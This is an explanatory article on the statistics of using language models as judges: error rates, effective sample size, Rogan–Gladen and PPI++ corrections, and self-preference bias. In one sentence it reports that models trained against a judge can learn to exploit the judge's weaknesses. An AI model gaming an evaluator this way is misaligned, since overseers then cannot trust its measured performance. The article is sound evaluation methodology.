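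Evaluators can avoid misreading a classifier's F1 by reporting it next to the F1 of a judge that accepts every answer. If a share p of the answers is adequate, that judge's F1 is 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.67 when half of the answers are adequate and 0.95 when 90% are. When 90% are adequate, a classifier with an F1 of 0.90 therefore has a lower F1 than accepting every answer would give.

### Ten answers to one question

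Several answers to one question are not independent tests of a classifier. If the classifier misreads a passage, it may well make the same mistake about most of the answers to that question. The usual adjustment for this is

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of answers, m is the number per question and ρ is the correlation between the classifier's errors on two answers to the same question. With 500 answers to 50 questions, m is 10. If ρ is 0.5, the effective sample is 500/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 91 answers.

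The value 0.5 is illustrative but realistic. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on eight answers to one prompt. They add that the prompt's difficulty may explain part of the correlation. The cause matters little to the evaluator, because errors that cluster on hard prompts still carry less information than errors spread evenly.

The adjustment matters most when reporting uncertainty. The classifier in the four-generator table correctly judged 76% of OPT-30B's answers. A sample of 500 independent answers would give a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 80%, but the effective sample of 91 widens it to about 67% to 85%.

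Labelling more answers to the same questions barely helps. With 50 questions and a ρ of 0.5, the effective sample size cannot exceed 50/0.5 = 100, however many answers people label. The next table shows how much more the evaluator learns from 500 labels when they cover more questions.

| Questions | Answers per question | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 91 |
| 100 | 5 | 167 |
| 250 | 2 | 333 |
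| 500 | 1 | 500 |

Judging several answers per question can be a better use of people's time than judging one, since each new question may come with a passage to read. Suppose reading a passage and question takes two minutes and judging an answer takes 20 seconds. In four and a half hours, a labeller could judge ten answers to each of 50 questions, three to each of 90, or one to each of 115. The effective sample sizes are 91, 135 and 115 respectively, so three answers per question is the best of these options.

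In practice ρ is unknown, and it may differ between sensitivity and specificity. The cluster bootstrap avoids having to estimate it. A program draws 50 questions at random from the 50 in the test, allowing repeats, and keeps all the answers to each question it draws. It then recalculates the error rates and repeats the process thousands of times. The spread of the recalculated rates shows how uncertain the original estimates are. The program must draw whole questions, not single answers. Tiwari resampled 300 responses one at a time, although there were three for each of 100 questions, so the published intervals may be too narrow.

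### Estimating error rates from few labels

Human labels can be wrong too, and even when they are right, a small calibration set leaves the error rates uncertain. Ilia and Aziz (2026) used a Bayesian model that accounts for both problems. The model is hierarchical, meaning that the verdicts depend on properties of the answers and judges, and these properties have probability distributions of their own.

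Each answer i has a probability θᵢ of being adequate. As described earlier, its distribution starts from half a vote each way and adds the human votes. Each judge j has a sensitivity sⱼ and a specificity cⱼ. For an automatic judge, the model initially treats every value of these from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The probability that judge j accepts answer i is then

θᵢ sⱼ + (1 − θᵢ)(1 − cⱼ)

The first term is the probability that the answer is adequate and the judge accepts it, and the second is the probability that the answer is inadequate but the judge still accepts it. If two people have accepted an answer, θ has a mean of 0.83. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 would accept that answer with probability 0.83 × 0.9 + 0.17 × 0.2 = 0.78.

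A program then draws thousands of combinations of θ, s and c, in proportion to how plausible each is given the observed verdicts. This gives a range of likely values for each judge, which narrows as the number of labels grows. In the simpler case where the human labels are certain, a judge that correctly rejects 8 of 10 inadequate answers has a specificity between 0.48 and 0.94 with 95% probability. If it rejects 80 of 100, the range is 0.71 to 0.87.

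Ilia and Aziz found that just 100 labelled answers for each combination of generator and question set were enough to tell good judges from bad ones. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers to TriviaQA, exact matching with the references was a bad judge. ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, was a middling judge when it accepted scores above 0.3 and a good one when it accepted scores above 0.1. Two prompted language models were also good, but the ranges for the best three judges were too similar to rank them. Changing ROUGE-L's threshold therefore mattered more than choosing among the best judges. Ilia and Aziz warn that choosing a judge because it did well in someone else's published test is risky.

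The model works poorly when each answer has only one human label, as most of Ilia and Aziz's did. One vote in favour gives θ a mean of 0.75, so under the model even a perfect judge would match a single human vote only 75% of the time. If an evaluator fits one classifier alone, the model will push its estimated sensitivity and specificity towards 1 whether it matches 85% or 95% of the votes. Fitting many judges together, as Ilia and Aziz did, reduces the problem because the judges' verdicts also help to determine θ. An evaluator can also give the labels more weight from the start by replacing the half vote each way with a twentieth of a vote. This raises the mean after one vote to 1.05/1.10 = 0.95, which suits labellers who rarely make mistakes.

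Anyone who reuses the model should make two further changes. First, they should report the judge's sensitivity and specificity directly, because what the paper calls the true positive and true negative rates are shares of all answers. If 72% of answers are adequate and a judge's sensitivity is 0.85, the paper's true positive rate is about 0.61. Second, they should adjust the judge's error rates for each question when they sample several answers to it, or the ranges will be too narrow. The model does not include this adjustment because Ilia and Aziz used one greedy answer per question.

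### Strict and lenient judges

A strict judge rejects many adequate answers, and a lenient one accepts many inadequate answers. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) give the full table of results for a strict judge in *Beyond Case Law*. They asked language models questions that the public had sent to the government about South Korean fire-safety law. GPT-4o judged the answers by comparing them with the National Fire Agency's official replies, and two of the researchers checked its verdicts on answers that GPT-4o had written.

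| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o accepts | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o rejects | 10.8% | 27.1% |

People judged 72.0% of the answers adequate and 28.0% inadequate. GPT-4o correctly passed 61.2% of all answers and correctly failed 27.1%, so its sensitivity was 61.2/72.0 = 0.85 and its specificity was 27.1/28.0 = 0.97. It agreed with people on 88.3% of answers, and Cohen's kappa comes to about 0.74, lower than the 0.88 between the two human raters. In total, GPT-4o passed 62.1% of answers, about ten points below the share people judged adequate, though an evaluator who knows both error rates can adjust for such a gap.

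The true share of adequate answers happens to be the same as in the next-word test, so the two judges' F1 scores can be compared. GPT-4o's is 0.91 and the next-word classifier's is 0.84. Their specificities differ by much more, 0.79.

Chae and colleagues traced most of the wrong rejections to short official replies. GPT-4o treated these replies as complete and marked answers down for giving more detail. It also rejected some answers that were correct but less specific than the official reply. The prompt may have contributed to this, since it required an accepted answer to be "sufficiently comprehensive" compared with the official reply. The few wrong acceptances included general answers that did not name a necessary body, such as a ministry.

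The next table compares this judge with others with known error rates. The error rates in the first four rows are reconstructed from rates in Ilia and Aziz's 2024 study, pooled over four generators for the passage questions. The word-overlap judge accepts an answer if its ROUGE-L score against a reference is above 0.3.

| Judge | Task | Share adequate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
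| Mistral 12B, no references | Next words | 72% | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Mistral 12B, no references | Passage questions, sampled answers | 45% | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Word overlap with references | Passage questions, greedy answers | 69% | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3.5 with references | Passage questions, greedy answers | 69% | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o with official reply | Fire-safety law | 72% | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

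The same Mistral model was extremely lenient about next words and fairly balanced about passage questions, so a model's name is a poor guide to whether it will be too lenient or too strict. A matching pass rate is also not evidence that individual verdicts are reliable. GPT-3.5 wrongly accepted 14 of the 200 greedy answers and wrongly rejected another 14, so its pass rate was exactly right despite 28 wrong verdicts.

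Gupta and Joshi conclude that model-based verifiers more often lean towards accepting. In one study of mathematics problems, a language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. But another model-based verifier accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Rule-based checkers, which compare an answer with a reference by fixed rules, usually lean towards rejecting. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they accepted 86% to 93% of the correct answers. On general science questions, where correct answers vary more in form, they accepted only 35% to 58% of the correct answers.

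Gupta and Joshi attribute whether a judge is too strict or too lenient to what it checks and who built it. This fits GPT-4o's strictness about fire-safety law, where the judge had to check for completeness as well as truth. Most of their evidence comes from mathematics and code, so it suggests that judges may be lenient in open-ended question answering but can't be used to estimate how often. They also report that models trained against a judge can learn to exploit its weaknesses, so error rates measured on ordinary answers may not hold for answers optimised to pass the judge.

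### A recent judge with high agreement

Labels from more recent judges can closely match human labels. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6-Sol to judge answers to questions on which reliable sources disagree. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. They gave the judge the question, the answer and the verified alternatives. It marked recall as complete if the answer gave every alternative, partial if only some, and failed if it gave none or made a clear error. Three graduate students used the same labels to check the judge on answers from four models.

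| Generator | Agreement with people | Complete recall, people | Complete recall, judge | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 92.8% | 44.5% | 45.8% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 92.6% | 36.8% | 38.8% | 2.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 90.1% | 40.4% | 41.9% | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.4% | 35.2% | 36.1% | 0.9 |

The judge's average agreement with the human labels was 92.2%, and its average kappa was 0.85. It ranked the four models in the same order as people did. It slightly overstated complete recall for all four, which suggests it is mildly lenient, but its average error of 1.4 points is small compared with most of the differences between the models.

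These results do not show how well the judge would separate adequate answers from inadequate ones. An answer to the Mother Teresa question that gives one of the two dates is adequate under the criterion used here, so complete and partial recall would both count as adequate. On the full benchmark, the judge marked only 2% to 5% of these four models' answers as failed, so most of the measured agreement must concern the distinction between complete and partial recall. A judge could miss half of the failed answers and lose only one to three points of agreement. The paper gives overall agreement for each model but no table of the individual labels, so the judge's specificity for adequacy remains unknown.

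### Repeatable verdicts and changing ones

Running a judge several times is easy but measures only repeatability. Tiwari had two small language models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score each of 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% of answers | 92.3% of answers |
| Correlation with average human score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
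| Average size of error | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average score minus average human score | +23.0 points | +9.5 points |

LLaMA-3-8B was the more repeatable but less accurate judge. It scored answers 23 points too high on average and made nearly the same mistakes every time. Disagreement among the nine human raters can't explain the low correlations, since their scores were almost perfectly correlated with each other. However, both judges are small and old by current standards, and the answers came from a very weak generator. The experiment shows that a repeatable judge can be badly wrong, but not how often this happens with current models.

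One judge's score changed at least once on 2.7% of answers, and the other's on 7.7%. A change from 71 to 72 rarely matters, but some changes will reverse the result when there is a pass mark or a yes-or-no verdict. Setting the temperature to zero makes reversals rarer, but the setting has no effect on some current models.

Random reversals in the judge's verdicts don't invalidate the measured error rates, provided the judge runs the same way in the test and in use. Suppose that on each run a judge has an independent 80% chance of accepting any adequate answer. A majority vote over three runs will accept 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90% of adequate answers. If the evaluator tests the majority vote but later uses single runs to save money, the sensitivity will be 80% rather than the reported 90%.

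Repeated runs can't correct a mistake the judge makes in most runs. If a judge misreads a passage and accepts a wrong answer in nine runs out of ten, a majority vote over three runs will accept it 97% of the time. Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine leading judges were so alike that the panel was worth only about two independent votes.

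The evaluator should run the judge at least twice on the human-labelled calibration set and report the share of verdicts that change between runs, separately from the error rates. The report should also state the judge's model version, prompt and output limit. If a vendor updates the model, the evaluator can run the new version on the same set and check whether the error rates have changed.

### Preference for a model's own output

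A language model may favour its own answers, which would distort any comparison where one of the generators is also the judge.

The evidence from the two error tables is mixed. GPT-5.6-Sol overstated complete recall by 2.0 points for its own answers and by an average of 1.3 points for the other three models' answers. Pan and colleagues did not test whether this 0.8-point gap was more than chance. GPT-4o judged its own answers about fire-safety law strictly, but the human check in that study covered only those answers, so GPT-4o may have been even stricter with other models' answers.

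A higher pass rate for a judge's own answers doesn't prove favouritism, because the answers may really be better. The evaluator has to compare error rates. Suppose two generators each give 70% adequate answers, and the judge, which is the same model as one of them, accepts 90% of adequate answers from both. If it also accepts 30% of its own inadequate answers but only 15% of the other generator's, the pass rates will be

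0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.72 for its own answers

0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.675 for the other generator's answers

The judge's own model then appears to lead by 4.5 points when the two are equally good. Comparing false acceptances between the two generators shows the cause, but only if people have labelled enough inadequate answers from both. If that labelling is too expensive, the evaluator can use a judge from a different developer than any of the generators, or have two such judges mark all the answers and check whether the ranking changes.

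## Correcting the estimated share of adequate answers

An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can calculate how much its mistakes have changed the pass rate and correct for them. The correction takes only simple algebra, but it can make the estimate worse if the error rates were measured on answers unlike the ones being tested.

### How mistakes move the pass rate

Let θ be the true share of adequate answers and p the share that the judge accepts. Some acceptances are correct and some are mistakes, so on average

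p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

p = θJ + (1 − specificity)

The pass rate rises linearly with the share of adequate answers, from the judge's false acceptance rate when none are adequate to its sensitivity when all are. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, for which p = 0.6θ + 0.3, where p is the pass rate and θ is the true share of adequate answers.

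| True share | Pass rate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.42 | +0.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | −0.06 |

For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the errors cancel when the true share of adequate answers is 0.75, because the judge wrongly accepts 0.25 × 0.3 = 7.5% of all answers and wrongly rejects 0.75 × 0.1 = 7.5%. The pass rate is too high when the true share is below 0.75, since there are more inadequate answers to accept by mistake, and too low when it is above 0.75, since there are more adequate answers to reject by mistake. For any judge that is better than chance but imperfect, the errors cancel when the true share is (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity).

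An ordinary confidence interval does not account for this error, because it covers only random sampling variation. In simulations with this judge and 1,000 judged answers, Lee and colleagues found that the usual 95% interval around the pass rate almost never contained the true share of adequate answers, except near the crossing point.

### Working backwards to the true share

Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

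estimated θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If the judge above accepts 60% of answers, the estimated share of adequate answers is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.50.

The formula can give impossible values. A pass rate of 0.25 from the same judge would imply a share of −0.08, since even a set with no adequate answers should produce a pass rate of 0.30. Evaluators usually report such a result as zero, but they should also look for the cause. A small shortfall may be due to chance, but a large one suggests that the judge's error rates on these answers differ from the measured ones.

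The correction is meant for averages over many prompts, not for a single prompt, because a judge's mistakes tend to cluster on particular prompts.

The test of Ilia and Aziz's classifier on OPT-30B illustrates the formula. Of the 500 answers, 266 were adequate, a true share of 0.532, and the classifier accepted 278, a pass rate of 0.556. With a sensitivity of 0.797, a specificity of 0.718 and a J of 0.515, the estimator gives (0.556 + 0.718 − 1) / 0.515 = 0.532. This match is not evidence that the estimator is accurate, because the same 500 answers supplied both the error rates and the pass rate. In practice, the evaluator takes the error rates from labelled answers and applies them to a larger set that only the classifier has marked.

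### How uncertain the corrected share is

Suppose the judge marks 5,000 new OPT-30B answers and again accepts 55.6%. The corrected estimate is uncertain because the 5,000 answers are a sample and because the error rates come from only 500 labels. Lee and colleagues add up both sources. Writing s for sensitivity, c for specificity, n for the number of newly judged answers, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of adequate and inadequate answers in the calibration set, the variance is approximately

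[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁] / J²

Here the three terms in the bracket are 0.00005, 0.00019 and 0.00017. Dividing their sum by 0.515² gives 0.00155, so the standard error is 0.039 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.61. The published interval also includes small adjustments for calibration sets with few labels, and it cuts off values below 0 or above 1.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the calibration set, so having the judge mark another 5,000 answers would hardly narrow the interval. The formula also treats the answers as independent, so with ten answers per question it gives an interval that is too narrow. Resampling whole questions, as described earlier, is safer.

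The number of labels needed depends heavily on the case. Lee and colleagues give an example in which the judge with error rates of 0.1 and 0.3 accepts 30% of a very large set of answers, and they estimate that an interval shorter than 0.1 requires about 200 labels. Their formula gives a length of 0.13 with 100 labels of each kind and just under 0.10 with 200 of each kind, so an evaluator would need about 400 in total. Even this case needs relatively few labels, because the estimated share is zero and cutting the interval off at zero removes more than half of it. If the same judge accepted 60% of answers, an interval of that length would require about 640 labels in total.

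The evaluator can save some labels by dividing them unequally between adequate and inadequate answers. The rule that Lee and colleagues derive is

m₀ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √κ × m₁

where κ is the judge's false acceptance rate divided by its false rejection rate. It puts more labels where the judge errs more often and where there are more answers for it to err on. For the same judge κ is 3. With 200 labels, the rule assigns 160 to inadequate answers if the pass rate is 0.30, but only 50 if it is 0.84. Since κ is unknown at the start, they suggest a pilot of about ten answers of each kind. The division doesn't bias the error rates, because each rate concerns only one kind of answer. But nobody knows whether an answer is adequate until someone has labelled it, so the rule mainly helps people who already have a stock of labelled answers or can guess which generators will supply the kind they need.

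The corrected estimate may be no more precise than a count of the human labels alone. The 500 labels for OPT-30B give a share of 0.532 ± 0.044, while the corrected estimate from 5,000 machine verdicts has a margin of ±0.077. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction does better than counting, assuming unlimited machine verdicts. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, J has to exceed about 0.71, and the true share must not be too close to 0 or 1. At a J of 0.8, the share has to lie between 0.17 and 0.83. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies, met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval.

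### Borrowing error rates from another generator

The correction would need far fewer labels if the evaluator could measure the judge's error rates once, on one set of labelled answers, and apply them to every new generator. This is valid if the judge's error rates on adequate and inadequate answers are each the same for all generators.

The OPT models show what happens when it doesn't. On OPT-2.7B's answers, the same judge had a sensitivity of 0.751, a specificity of 0.784 and a J of 0.535. Using these rates to correct OPT-30B's pass rate gives

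(0.556 + 0.784 − 1) / 0.535 = 0.635

The raw pass rate is 2.4 points too high, and the corrected rate is 10.3 points too high. The true gap between the models is 17.0 points, but the gap between their raw pass rates is 14.6, and correcting both with OPT-2.7B's error rates gives 27.3.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of this error. If generator A borrows the error rates measured on generator B, the estimate for A is off by

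[θ_A (s_A − s_B) − (1 − θ_A)(c_A − c_B)] / J_B

For OPT-30B this is (0.532 × 0.046 + 0.468 × 0.066) / 0.535 = 0.103. Dividing by J enlarges any mismatch, so the same numerator of 0.055 would cause an error of 18 points at a J of 0.3 and 55 points at a J of 0.1.

The terms partly cancel if the judge is better at classifying both the adequate and the inadequate answers of one generator. Here they add up, because the judge was more lenient with OPT-30B, accepting a larger share of both its adequate and its inadequate answers.

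### A comparison with the wrong sign

Fiedler tested borrowed error rates on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, using the answer key as the ground truth. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning was sound enough to reach the correct answer. The table gives J for each combination, and whether the 95% interval for the difference between the two models excludes zero.

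| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 | Difference excludes zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | No |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | No |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | Yes |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | Yes |
| Law | Mistral Large | 0.14 | 0.18 | No |
| Law | Gemma 4 31B | 0.39 | 0.49 | No |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | 0.34 | 0.45 | No |
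| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | 0.37 | 0.43 | No |

Some of these values are low partly because of the task. A model can reach the right letter by weak reasoning, and a judge that rejects the reasoning is then counted as wrong. Judges of short factual answers may do better. But one judge's J in the table differs by a factor of four between subjects with the same generator, which is a reason not to apply error rates measured on one kind of question to another.

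The next table compares the two models when Mistral Large is the judge. Each figure is Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5's, in percentage points, with a 95% interval.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw pass rates | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
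| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but the raw pass rates put it well behind. Correcting them with Qwen's error rates more than doubled the error in the estimated difference, and the interval still excluded zero. The other judge also reversed the ranking. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval was then too wide to show which model was better.

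The mathematics result is more worrying in one way, because the usual check would not have detected the problem. The interval for the difference in J included zero, yet borrowing made a tie look like a nine-point lead for Qwen.

A comparison of raw pass rates can also be correct by luck. In law, Mistral Large accepted 72% of Gemma 3's answers and 70% of Qwen's, when only 33% and 31% were adequate. Both pass rates were 39 points too high, so the difference between them was almost exactly correct.

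Fiedler recommends that evaluators report the following:

- whether the published figure is a raw pass rate or a corrected one, and by which method
- whether the generators share a calibration set, and how many labels it has
- sensitivity, specificity and J for each generator, with intervals
- for comparisons, the difference in J between the generators, with an interval
- which sources of chance the final interval covers

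When J is low, the claim should be weaker, whichever method produced the estimate. If J clearly differs between two generators, they can't share error rates. A difference near zero doesn't establish that they can, as the OPT models show, with J values only 0.02 apart. If the judge accepts more of both adequate and inadequate answers from one generator, J can stay the same while the correction borrowed from the other generator fails. Evaluators should therefore also compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

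Measuring a scorer's error rates separately for each prompt takes many labels. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, studied an automatic scorer that looks for unsupported claims in answers about films, cities and scientists that don't exist. The scorer's F1 was 0.92 overall, but its false-positive rate ranged from 3% after one follow-up prompt to 33% after another. On the same 300 cases, the scorer's rate of unsupported claims was 11.3 points higher after a prompt that pressed the model for a confident answer than after a neutral one. The difference was 7.0 points according to the reference labels. Correcting each prompt's rate with error rates from 48 labelled responses gave a difference of 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. The reference labels came from another language model, so the study measures agreement between machines, but the interval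 would have been about as wide with 48 human labels.

### Prediction-powered inference

If people have to label some of every generator's answers anyway, there is a more efficient way to use the labels. Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, give the version most evaluators now use, which for a share is

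estimated θ = (human share in the calibration set) + λ × (pass rate on the new answers − pass rate on the calibration set)

The number λ sets how much weight the judge gets. At 0 the estimate is simply the human share, and at 1 it is the original form of prediction-powered inference. PPI++ chooses the value that makes the variance smallest. For yes-or-no verdicts, that is roughly

λ = n/(n + m) × (share adequate among accepted answers − share adequate among rejected answers)

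where m is the size of the calibration set. In the OPT-30B data 76% of the accepted answers and 24% of the rejected ones were adequate. With 500 labels and 5,000 newly judged answers, λ is 10/11 × (0.763 − 0.243) = 0.47.

Suppose the judge accepts 58.0% of the new answers, compared with 55.6% of the labelled ones. The table shows the result of applying each method to this 2.4-point rise. The margins of error are calculated as if all the answers were independent.

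| Method | λ | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 0.532 | ±0.044 |
| PPI++ | 0.47 | 0.543 | ±0.038 |
| Original prediction-powered inference | 1 | 0.556 | ±0.045 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.94 | 0.579 | ±0.077 |

Rogan–Gladen fits into the table because, as Fiedler proves, it is the same formula with λ equal to 1/J. PPI++ assumes that both sets of answers come from the same source. Their true shares of adequate answers are then equal in the long run, and a difference in pass rates mostly reflects which answers happened to land in the labelled set, so PPI++ uses less than half of the rise. Rogan–Gladen nearly doubles the rise because it assumes a real change that the judge's mistakes have shrunk.

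The original method does slightly worse here than the human labels alone. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that this happens when the verdicts vary a lot but are only weakly correlated with the truth, and that PPI++ avoids the problem in large samples by lowering λ.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples PPI++ has the smallest variance any such method can reach. The original form of PPI is less efficient, and Rogan–Gladen is less efficient still. The gap is largest for poor judges, because Rogan–Gladen divides by J, while PPI++ gives the judge less weight as J approaches zero and ends up with the human share. In the paper's simulations with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, so that J was 0.2, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

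Another test of the methods used votes from Chatbot Arena comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. Each calibration set was a tenth of the votes, or only 40 to 50 votes. The average 90% interval was 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen, while an ordinary interval from 40 to 50 votes, without the judge, is about 0.25 wide. With judges this weak and so few labels, PPI++ gave much narrower intervals than Rogan–Gladen but was no better than ignoring the judge.

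### Which correction to use

PPI++ relies on the labelled answers being a random sample of the answers under study. Lee and colleagues argue that this is often untrue. People tend to label a calibration set once, sometimes choosing answers to reveal the judge's mistakes. The answers to be tested arrive later and may be better or worse than the labelled ones.

The earlier judge, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, accepts 45% of the labelled answers if 25% of them are adequate, and 60% of the new answers if 50% of them are adequate. Rogan–Gladen gives the right share for the new answers, 0.50. The original form of prediction-powered inference adds the 0.15 rise in the acceptance rate to the labelled share of 0.25, which gives 0.40. PPI++ does worse, at about 0.32, because it treats most of the rise as chance. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern for the original form in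 simulations where they varied the labelled share from 0.25 to 0.75. Chen and colleagues leave such shifts to future work.

The Rogan–Gladen correction is accurate in this example only because the judge's error rates stayed the same. The share of adequate answers usually changes because the generator is new or the questions are harder, and these changes tend to alter the error rates too, as they did for the OPT models and in biology. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the length or style of answers could also alter the error rates. They suggest measuring the rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group and then combining the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a related method, which builds the error rates into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate and can let them vary between groups of answers.

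Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts doesn't avoid the problem. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) points out that after a change of task, a judge can still rank answers correctly while its probabilities become unusable.

For a published comparison of a few generators, it is better to label a random sample of each one's answers and use PPI++, which was the most reliable method in Fiedler's tests. With the same total number of labels as the borrowed correction, it estimated the mathematics difference at −0.9 points (−8.4 to +5.9), close to the true +0.3. In biology, its estimate of +14.9 points (+5.9 to +23.7) had the right sign but was too high, as the true difference was +4.8. When J is near zero, the estimate depends mainly on the labelled questions, and Gemma 3 may have done unusually well on those.

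Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates suits other tasks, such as tracking successive versions of one system when nobody can label answers from each version. The evaluator should still label a small sample occasionally to check that sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

### When the human labels are in doubt

Both corrections move the pass rate towards the rate that human labels would give. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people either agree or have settled their disagreements by a fixed procedure, and that the resulting labels are the truth.

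Plain labelling mistakes break this assumption in a way that is easy to miss. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that a judge's measured error rates then describe its agreement with the labeller instead of its correctness. Suppose people mislabel 5% of adequate answers and 5% of inadequate ones, independently of the judge, and half of the calibration answers are adequate. The judge's sensitivity then appears to be 0.87 instead of 0.90, and its specificity 0.67 instead of 0.70. If 80% of the new answers are adequate, the judge accepts 78% of them, and Rogan–Gladen gives

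(0.78 + 0.67 − 1) / 0.54 = 0.83

This estimate matches neither the true share, 0.80, nor the share that the same people would have accepted, 0.77. It would be correct if half of the new answers were adequate, as in the calibration set. Labelling mistakes therefore cause the largest error when the true share has changed, which is also the situation that favours Rogan–Gladen.

An evaluator who knows the human labellers' error rates can remove the effect of their errors, provided that the labellers and the judge err independently. This is doubtful for ambiguous questions, where a labeller and a language model may overlook the same interpretation and reject the same good answer. The judge then looks more accurate than it is, and no correction based on those labels will recover the good answers that both rejected.

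If people disagree because both verdicts are defensible, there is no single true share of adequate answers. In the earlier example, where 30 of 100 answers were doubtful, the share was 50% with forced-choice labels and 80% when an answer counted as adequate if it was adequate under some reading. A correction would move the same pass rate towards 50% or 80%, depending on which labels it used. The choice of annotators can matter as much as the choice of rule, so *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares language-model judges with each population of annotators separately.

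PPI++ is more practical than Rogan–Gladen for disputed answers, because the human label doesn't have to be yes or no. If three people in five accept an answer, the evaluator can enter 0.6, and the method estimates the average share of accepting votes. Rogan–Gladen requires every answer to be labelled adequate or inadequate. An evaluator who uses it can run the correction twice, counting the disputed answers first as adequate and then as inadequate, re-measuring the judge's error rates each time, and publish both results.

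## Using the share of adequate answers as a confidence score

The corrections in the last section work for averages over many prompts. A system deciding whether to show a particular answer needs a score for each prompt, which ProbAR can supply. How well this works depends on how the judge errs on individual prompts and whether the samples add information the judge doesn't already have.

### The first experiments

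Ilia and Aziz proposed ProbAR in 2024 and tested it on the same four OPT models whose answers they labelled by hand. These 2022 models are far weaker than current ones, so the results show that the method can work but not how well it works today. For each prompt, they drew ten samples, calculated several confidence measures from them, and tested how well each predicted whether the generator's official answer was correct.

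| Task | Prompts | Official answer | How correctness was decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions (Abg-CoQA) | 123 ambiguous, 123 unambiguous | Greedy answer | GPT-3.5, shown the references |
| Factual questions (AmbigQA) | 1,070 ambiguous | Greedy answer | GPT-3.5, shown the references |
| Next words (Provo Corpus) | 100 passages, and the same 100 with an unrelated passage swapped in | One random sample | Exact match with a word that people had supplied |

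ProbAR was compared with three alternatives: semantic entropy, plain entropy over distinct strings, and a self-assessment called P(Adequate). For P(Adequate), the OPT model is given the question, its own samples and its official answer, and chooses between "Plausible" and "Not Plausible". The score is the probability it assigns to "Plausible".

ProbAR had the highest AUROC in nearly every comparison. It led on both ambiguous and unambiguous passage questions, although in one case the two entropies did about as well. It also led for all four generators on next-word prediction, and for all but OPT-13B on AmbigQA.

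We can learn little about ambiguity from the AmbigQA result. Ilia and Aziz found that the samples for these questions differed mostly in wording, so the generators seldom gave the several good answers that make semantic entropy misleading. They think ProbAR did better on the unambiguous passage questions because it can detect errors that the generator makes confidently.

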